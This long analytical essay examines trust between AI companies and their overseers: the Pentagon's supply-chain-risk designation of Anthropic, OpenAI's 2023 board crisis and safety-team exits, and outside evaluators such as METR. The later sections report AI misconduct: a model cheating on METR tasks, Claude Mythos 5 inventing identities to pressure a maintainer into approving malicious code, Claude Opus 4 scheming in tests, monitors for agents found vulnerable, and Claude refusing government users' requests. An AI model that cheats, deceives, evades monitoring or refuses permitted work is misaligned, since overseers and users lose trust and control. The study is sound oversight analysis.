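Hegseth made the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital AI technology during a war.

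In its final ruling on September 25, the D.C. Circuit decided two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The government therefore did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy.

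Katsas held that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that there was a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. He described the episode over the military operation as a dispute about whether the contract allowed that use of Claude, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

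On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. He also found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

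| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who may pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Was there such a risk?** | No, there was no basis for expecting sabotage | Yes, Claude might not perform as the Pentagon needed |
| **Reason for the government's action** | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
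| **Notice** | Required before the measures took effect | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |

The two courts were partly answering different questions. Lin relied on the fact that nobody at Anthropic can interfere with a model once it is installed. Katsas was also concerned about what the company trains into Claude beforehand, since that training can lead the model to refuse an order without any later interference. A military customer has good reason to worry about this even if it fully trusts the supplier.

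It is less clear how much the past refusals prove. In Lin's court, government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov might still refuse a task in the field, but the Pentagon tests it before installation with prompts that imitate real tasks, which should reveal at least some of these refusals.

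The ruling could also affect many companies besides Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", a description that fits every large AI model. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and creating more uncertainty for contractors.

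Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She was on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April, but she sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing. Four judges, including Lin, have given a final ruling on one of the designations, and they are split two to two.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with the court's precedents. In August the same court had held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labelling it a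 "Chinese military company", because the government had shown no particular need for urgency.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, notes that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and thinks it will probably take this case too.

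For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Unless a higher court overturns it, Lin's ruling prevents agencies from enforcing the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. Even before that ruling, government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's post. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records their assurance that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

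### Cooperation over Mythos

While the lawsuits went on, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced a project to use Mythos, a powerful new model, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access to the model and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive".

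News reports from around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let more agencies use it. Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The government gave her no explanation.

One possible explanation is that a government might let a supplier help find flaws in software but not depend on it in combat, where the supplier's refusal could get people killed. Different agencies may also have disagreed. But neither explanation fits well with a fear that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its own models, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and handles some of its most sensitive work.

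Anthropic was suing the government while offering it early access to a valuable model. It had commercial reasons to stay on good terms, but it was less guarded than a company in a hostile attribution spiral might be.

### Misreading, bargaining or punishment

Michael's memo contains most of the elements of a hostile attribution spiral. Most of the acts he listed were ambiguous, and he chose the worst reading of each. He was also on the other side of the negotiation at the December meeting, so he could have asked Amodei what the offer of exceptions meant. Anthropic's refusal of "all lawful uses" is different, because the company said openly what it would not accept and why.

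He also treated Anthropic's growing publicity as further evidence of hostility. Some of it, such as the January essay, came before Hegseth's threat. But Amodei's statement of February 26 responded to a three-day public ultimatum, and many companies in that position would have defended themselves publicly whether or not they were hostile.

The government's suspicion did not change much with the evidence. Amodei's assurance about the operation made no visible difference. When the claim about a shutdown failed, the government kept the designation and relied on the claim about poisoned updates instead. Lawyers tend to defend a decision with whatever arguments are left, so this shift is weaker evidence of what officials privately believed. The suspicion also did not rest on a record of broken promises or concealment, as warranted distrust would. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic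 software for malicious changes, and it reported no sign of any to Lin.

Pressure made some of Anthropic's conduct worse from the Pentagon's point of view: the company responded with a furious memo and two lawsuits. But Anthropic also kept sending contract drafts and offered Mythos. This mixed response fits neither the deterrence model, which predicts that firmness would make Anthropic concede, nor the spiral model, which predicts that firmness would make it less cooperative in every respect.

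Officials may also have misread nothing and simply been bargaining. Hegseth's two threats on February 24 contradict each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Nobody who feared sabotage by Anthropic would force it to supply the software. Both threats make sense, however, as ways to deter Anthropic from refusing. Bargaining would also explain why Michael was still sending drafts on March 4.

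Punishment explains better than bargaining alone why Trump acted before the deadline and said the government would never deal with Anthropic again. A negotiator usually gains by keeping a deal possible. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company and would probably have settled quietly afterwards. Other AI companies were watching, and Hegseth had just told Amodei that none of them had raised such objections.

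The order of events also supports this explanation. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote his analysis of the risk on the Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on the Tuesday. In a spiral, suspicion leads to the defensive response, but here the written case for suspicion came after the response. An official following the enforcement pyramid would have started with something milder, such as letting the contract lapse, especially since Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

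Still, misreading probably played some part, even if officials also found it useful to believe the worst of Anthropic. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which is close to how Michael had understood the offer of exceptions. The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off was also easy to disprove, so it looks more like a mistake than a carefully chosen pretext.

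The known facts best fit the view that the government was punishing Anthropic, partly because it had misread the company. The appeals court's majority would disagree. In its view, the Pentagon acted because a supplier had refused an essential term, which requires neither malice nor error. That could explain why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but it does not explain the language of the posts or the boycott, which the government could not defend.

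There is little sign of capture. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to need up to six months to replace it. That dependence seems to have made officials more determined that the supplier should have no say, although dependence can also make an overseer lenient.

What Hegseth believed on February 24 remains unknown. The Pentagon's file contains only one document about Anthropic's supply chain risk from before the posts, a contractor's preliminary report dated February 26, two days after his threat. Lin found no evidence in the report of the dangers that Michael later described.

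## OpenAI's board and its safety staff

A company's directors can ask for far more information than a customer like the Pentagon can, but most of it comes from the chief executive they supervise. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decided it could no longer believe its chief executive, Sam Altman. It dismissed him on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday.

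OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that sold its products. The directors' duty was to the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits everyone. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

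Much of the evidence about that week comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder who accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had not sued over Altman's dismissal, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

### What the directors believed

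Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes McCauley's sworn testimony about six incidents that led to the firing. By this account, Altman:

- told the board that a safety panel had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model, when it had not approved them all;
- did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had begun in India without the panel's review;
- did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT;
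- wrongly said that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review;
- falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board;
- dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.

Some of these acts are more ambiguous than others. Toner, for example, learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report that she took this as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview, using a type of model its customers already had, so Altman may not have thought it needed the board's attention.

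The GPT-4 Turbo incident is harder to explain away because Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer. She testified that the two accounts did not match, and she sent the model for review to be safe. The two men may still have honestly remembered a conversation differently.

Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" (Fortune, 2024). After years of this, the four directors who fired him concluded that they could not believe him. But some of their evidence came from one person, Murati, by two routes. She spoke to directors herself, and she supplied most or all of the screenshots in a 52-page memo that Sutskever gave the outside directors. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever did not check Murati's claims with the other people involved because, he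 testified, it "didn't occur to me".

Sutskever also had reasons to want Altman gone. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reports that OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities that October after friction with Altman and Brockman. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

The outside directors had some experience of their own to draw on. The board learned by accident that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, after D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and followed them up. Toner testified that Altman should have disclosed this because he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that the ownership was a temporary legal arrangement from which Altman did not profit. Even if that is right, the directors needed to know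 about it to judge his independence.

### Toner's paper on signals

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions in AI. They concentrated on costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender will pay for if they fail to follow through. There are four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
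- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender pays at the outset, such as building facilities to test models.
- **Instalment costs** continue into the future, like regular inspections.
- **Reducible costs** come at the start, but the sender can recover them later, as when a company invests in models that are easier to understand.

One case study compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but the paper argued that the rush around ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had drowned out this signal. It offered the innocent explanation that ChatGPT had no such document because the underlying model was already in wide use. Anthropic had delayed the release of Claude, which the paper took as a sign that the company wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

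Altman emailed colleagues that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023) quotes him as writing, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." He had a point, since readers would take a director's criticism more seriously than a stranger's. Sutskever, who would soon vote to fire Altman, thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing Toner. Toner told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased some things better.

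Publishing the paper was an ambiguous act. Toner studied AI policy for a living, and a director who has to put a mission first may sometimes praise a competitor. But she also had a duty to the organisation she was criticising, and she could have warned Altman about the passage.

Altman tried to get Helen Toner off the board. According to McCauley, he did this partly by misrepresenting McCauley's views to another director. A person familiar with Altman's side told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that Altman acknowledged being "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board. When the directors compared their accounts, they took the episode as further proof that he was dishonest. This part of the dispute looks like a hostile attribution spiral, although inventing a colleague's opinion would be deceit, not just a defensive response.

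### Five days in November

The directors kept their plans secret. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about removing him "disappear". On November 17 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples, so employees had to guess what he had done.

Many employees guessed that Altman was in the right. McCauley testified that she had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, but more than 750 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them all.

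Murati's name came first on the letter. The board had made her interim chief executive, and her complaints had helped persuade it to act. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Toner testified Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her complaints had played a part. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see who would win and didn't realize that she could decide the outcome herself. Murati's own explanation is that OpenAI was close to falling apart and that people could not trust the board's process. She also said her complaints about Altman were entirely about management, so she may never have thought they justified firing him.

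The directors' later conduct made them look more hostile. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her reply may be correct as a statement about a nonprofit's duties, but the executives were trying to save the company. That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it, and the talks soon ended. Anyone who already saw Toner's paper as a favour to a competitor could have taken the talks as confirmation.

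Toner, for her part, felt threatened. Fortune (2023) reports that she accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. In a text message during the crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of buying out their shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares and changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Employees who believed in the mission would also have wanted to save the company, so one cannot tell from the letter how many signed it for the money.

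Altman returned with a new board, and D'Angelo was the only outside director who kept a seat. California Insider reports that Altman's conditions had included replacing the old directors and vetting the new ones with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* recounts that Musk's lawyer used messages from that weekend at the trial to question whether the nonprofit's board can really dismiss executives. OpenAI maintains that it can. The directors had the legal power to do so in 2023, but they could not use it without losing the company's staff.

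### What the outside review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a short summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found that a "breakdown in trust" had caused the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its powers and described its reasons accurately, but had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

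Toner said in December 2023 that the firing was about trust and not AI safety, although most of the incidents on McCauley's list involve safety. The directors claimed that Altman had misled them about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, not that the model was dangerous. A board that cannot rely on such answers cannot oversee safety, even if every product so far has been harmless.

The review is limited as evidence because OpenAI did not publish the full findings and the committee in charge consisted of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board, and that Taylor may have raised his own long connection with Altman as a concern. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. None of this proves that the committee was captured, but a published report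 would have let outsiders judge.

Altman answered under oath in May 2026. He described "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He denied having created a toxic culture of lying.

On this evidence, the directors had good reason to stop relying on Altman's word, but much weaker reason to dismiss him without a hearing. They could have asked Kwon what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo. They presumably avoided a hearing because it would have given Altman time to organise against them. He organised against them anyway, and they had no findings to show the staff. Sutskever now says secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

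### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led it. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power, and that the team never got close to 20%.

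The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could keep it while giving the team much less than a fifth of its computing power in a given year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team's share would be 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years. If the company was using 100 units a year by 2024, the team would receive only 5% of that year's total. A researcher who expected a fifth of the company's machines and a manager who planned a slow build-up could each think the other was acting in bad faith.

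OpenAI's later conduct makes this charitable reading less convincing. It dissolved the team within days of the resignations, ten months into a four-year programme, and said that spreading the work across its research groups would help it meet its safety goals. Altman conceded Leike's point that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". That August he wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. However, the original promise was for research on controlling future systems, while the new one could also cover routine safety work on current products. OpenAI published no figures for either promise that outsiders could check.

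OpenAI had made a specific public commitment, ended the programme early and then described the commitment differently, so the team's members had grounds for distrust without having to guess anyone's motives. OpenAI may have reorganised for good reasons, but it could have said openly that it was replacing the promise.

Sutskever's resignation is weaker evidence than Leike's. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, though many people took his resignation as a protest about safety.

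### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, about a month before Leike left. By Aschenbrenner's account, he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning. The company later fired him for leaking. He says the leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again.

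OpenAI says the security concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". It also disputes how he described its security and says it dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how confidential the document was without seeing it. Companies may forbid employees to share internal plans, and Aschenbrenner's good intentions would not change that. If he described it correctly, the warning about the board is more troubling. A board that relies on the chief executive for information needs some employees to contact it directly, as Sutskever and Murati had done a few months earlier. After that, managers could easily have seen a memo to the directors as the start of another revolt.

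### Exit agreements and equity

Besides facing managers' suspicion, internal overseers depend on the company for their pay, and many own shares that gain value when its products succeed. OpenAI was privately owned and decided who could sell shares and when, so a safety researcher who had left could still have most of their wealth in shares that were hard to sell without the company's cooperation.

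In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign. He thought this would cost him about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's wealth.

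Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed. *Vox* then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. The documents show that the threat was in the company's founding papers and did not come from one overzealous personnel officer. His signature does not prove that he lied, because executives sign many documents without reading every clause.

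OpenAI apologised, removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected staff's right to make such reports.

Distrust of OpenAI on this point was warranted, because the company had hidden the terms and stood to gain from former employees' silence. The agreements also made that silence almost useless as evidence, since people had the same reason to stay quiet whether or not they had complaints. Before May 2024, an outsider might have taken the silence as a sign that former employees had no serious complaints. The correction counts in OpenAI's favour, although it came only after the press had found out.

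### Later departures and dismissals

OpenAI closed another safety group, the AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work independently, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. Rosie Campbell, a team member, testified at Musk's trial that OpenAI gave the team the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. The Mendocino Voice reports that she thought the mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done".

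A third group, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI called the group's closure a routine reorganisation. The group's leader, Joshua Achiam, had publicly criticised OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits in a post that he said might put his career at risk. He stayed at the company with the new title of chief futurist, which counts against the idea that OpenAI always punishes dissent.

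*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president responsible for product policy, after she opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The public evidence doesn't favor either account, so someone who already distrusts OpenAI should be careful not to count her dismissal as further proof.

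Most of the closures are similarly ambiguous, since a company can close a safety team because it has stopped caring about the work or because it wants product teams to do it. OpenAI also kept hiring. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes that the company's head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026. Still, three closures in under two years make it harder for anyone inside the company to build the experience and standing an overseer needs.

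### The safety committee and the law

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to the change. In its agreements with them, OpenAI accepted that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and could stop the release of a model. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but only observe meetings of the company's board. Soon after, he told the Associated Press that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

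These arrangements deal with part of what went wrong in 2023. The committee can block one model without dismissing anyone, which is a milder sanction than the old board had and is in line with the enforcement pyramid. Two state officials also have an interest in whether OpenAI respects the committee's decisions. But the committee still needs employees to tell it what managers leave out. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline after the WilmerHale review and has since made agreements with outside assessors.

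A California law has protected some of these employees since January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

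Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, give them monthly updates on the company's response, and pass the reports to directors at least every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court could therefore decide a dispute like Aschenbrenner's on evidence from both sides.

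The Act would not have helped everyone in OpenAI's disputes. It covers only people whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not protect reports to the press or outside researchers. Aschenbrenner's security memo might have qualified, but the planning document he shared outside the company would not have. Leike's complaint about computing power would not have qualified either, unless he could have tied it to a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act.

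## Outside evaluators with access to a company's models

Unlike OpenAI's safety staff, outside evaluators don't depend on the AI company for a salary or shares, and no manager can fire them over an unwelcome memo. But the company still decides which models they may test, for how long, and how much they can publish, and it may not invite back evaluators whose criticism annoys it.

### What an evaluator needs

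In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. A short testing window is ambiguous, because a company hurrying to beat a rival may set the same deadline as one hoping testers will miss something.

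The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so outside evaluators who want to know what the model could otherwise do also need a version without those refusals. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also let METR read the model's raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up.

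The cheating made one of the main results almost meaningless. METR estimates how long a task must take a skilled person before a model fails at it half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

Test results are hard to interpret without internal data, and even a clean result can raise suspicion. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's misbehaviour. But it said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. METR's solution is to examine how the company trains and monitors its models, which an ordinary pre-release test does not allow.

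Finally, evaluators need the right to publish. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

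### Access for government institutes

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, *Politico* reported that Britain's new AI Safety Institute had been unable to test most of the leading models before release. The agreement was not binding and left the practical details open. Officials had some reason to feel let down, but companies had little experience of giving governments unreleased models, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that such testing was very difficult to carry out.

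Access soon improved. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the equivalent American institute access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

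OpenAI described some of the results in September 2025. The American institute had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, that could have let an attacker take control of it. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also gave the British institute versions of its models with some protections removed, so that the institute could test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Work like this leaves little room for hostile attribution, because an institute can show that an attack works and the company can fix the flaw without anyone asking why it was there.

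The British institute still tests Anthropic's most powerful models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of one test that went wrong. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

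Both institutes got access by agreement, so they too must stay on tolerable terms with the companies. In 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could presumably keep that pledge by choosing a private evaluator.

### METR and Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team employee-like access, an arrangement modeled on resident bank examiners. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic also supplied the team with equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

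By then METR had been criticising Anthropic in public for months. One of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in March 2026 METR reported several new vulnerabilities in them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had helped METR reach this view. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that METR could read but the public could not, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

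Anthropic then gave METR more access. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

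METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores on many tests. METR estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the central finding is significant despite these qualifications, but notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

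METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

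The public wording was literally accurate. A cautious author who thought the estimate was on the high side might have chosen it, but so might one who wanted readers to think the company was comfortably below an important number. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

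Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing doesn't settle whether METR changed Anthropic's mind, but the company ended up closer to METR's position.

### How they could disagree and keep working together

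METR's criticisms were specific, which is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic could correct a sentence or add evidence without admitting that it had tried to mislead anyone. METR also told readers where it agreed with the company. The most successful Australian nursing-home inspectors combined disapproval with respect in much the same way.

METR's views also seem to have followed the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's views therefore deserve more credence than those of an evaluator that had gone looking for proof of a cover-up.

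Anthropic had its own reasons to tolerate criticism. It had publicly promised stronger outside assessment in September, so ending METR's access in November would have been embarrassing. Helen Toner's paper on signals would call such a promise tying one's hands. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may find a company's claims about itself more believable if an outsider has checked them.

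However, the disagreement has had few consequences for Anthropic so far. METR did not conclude that a model was too dangerous to use, or that Anthropic should delay one. In 2025, another evaluator, Apollo Research, did recommend against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so readily in its tests. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model and released a later version, which it said had largely fixed the problem. A real test would come if an evaluator advised against releasing a finished model that Anthropic was about to sell.

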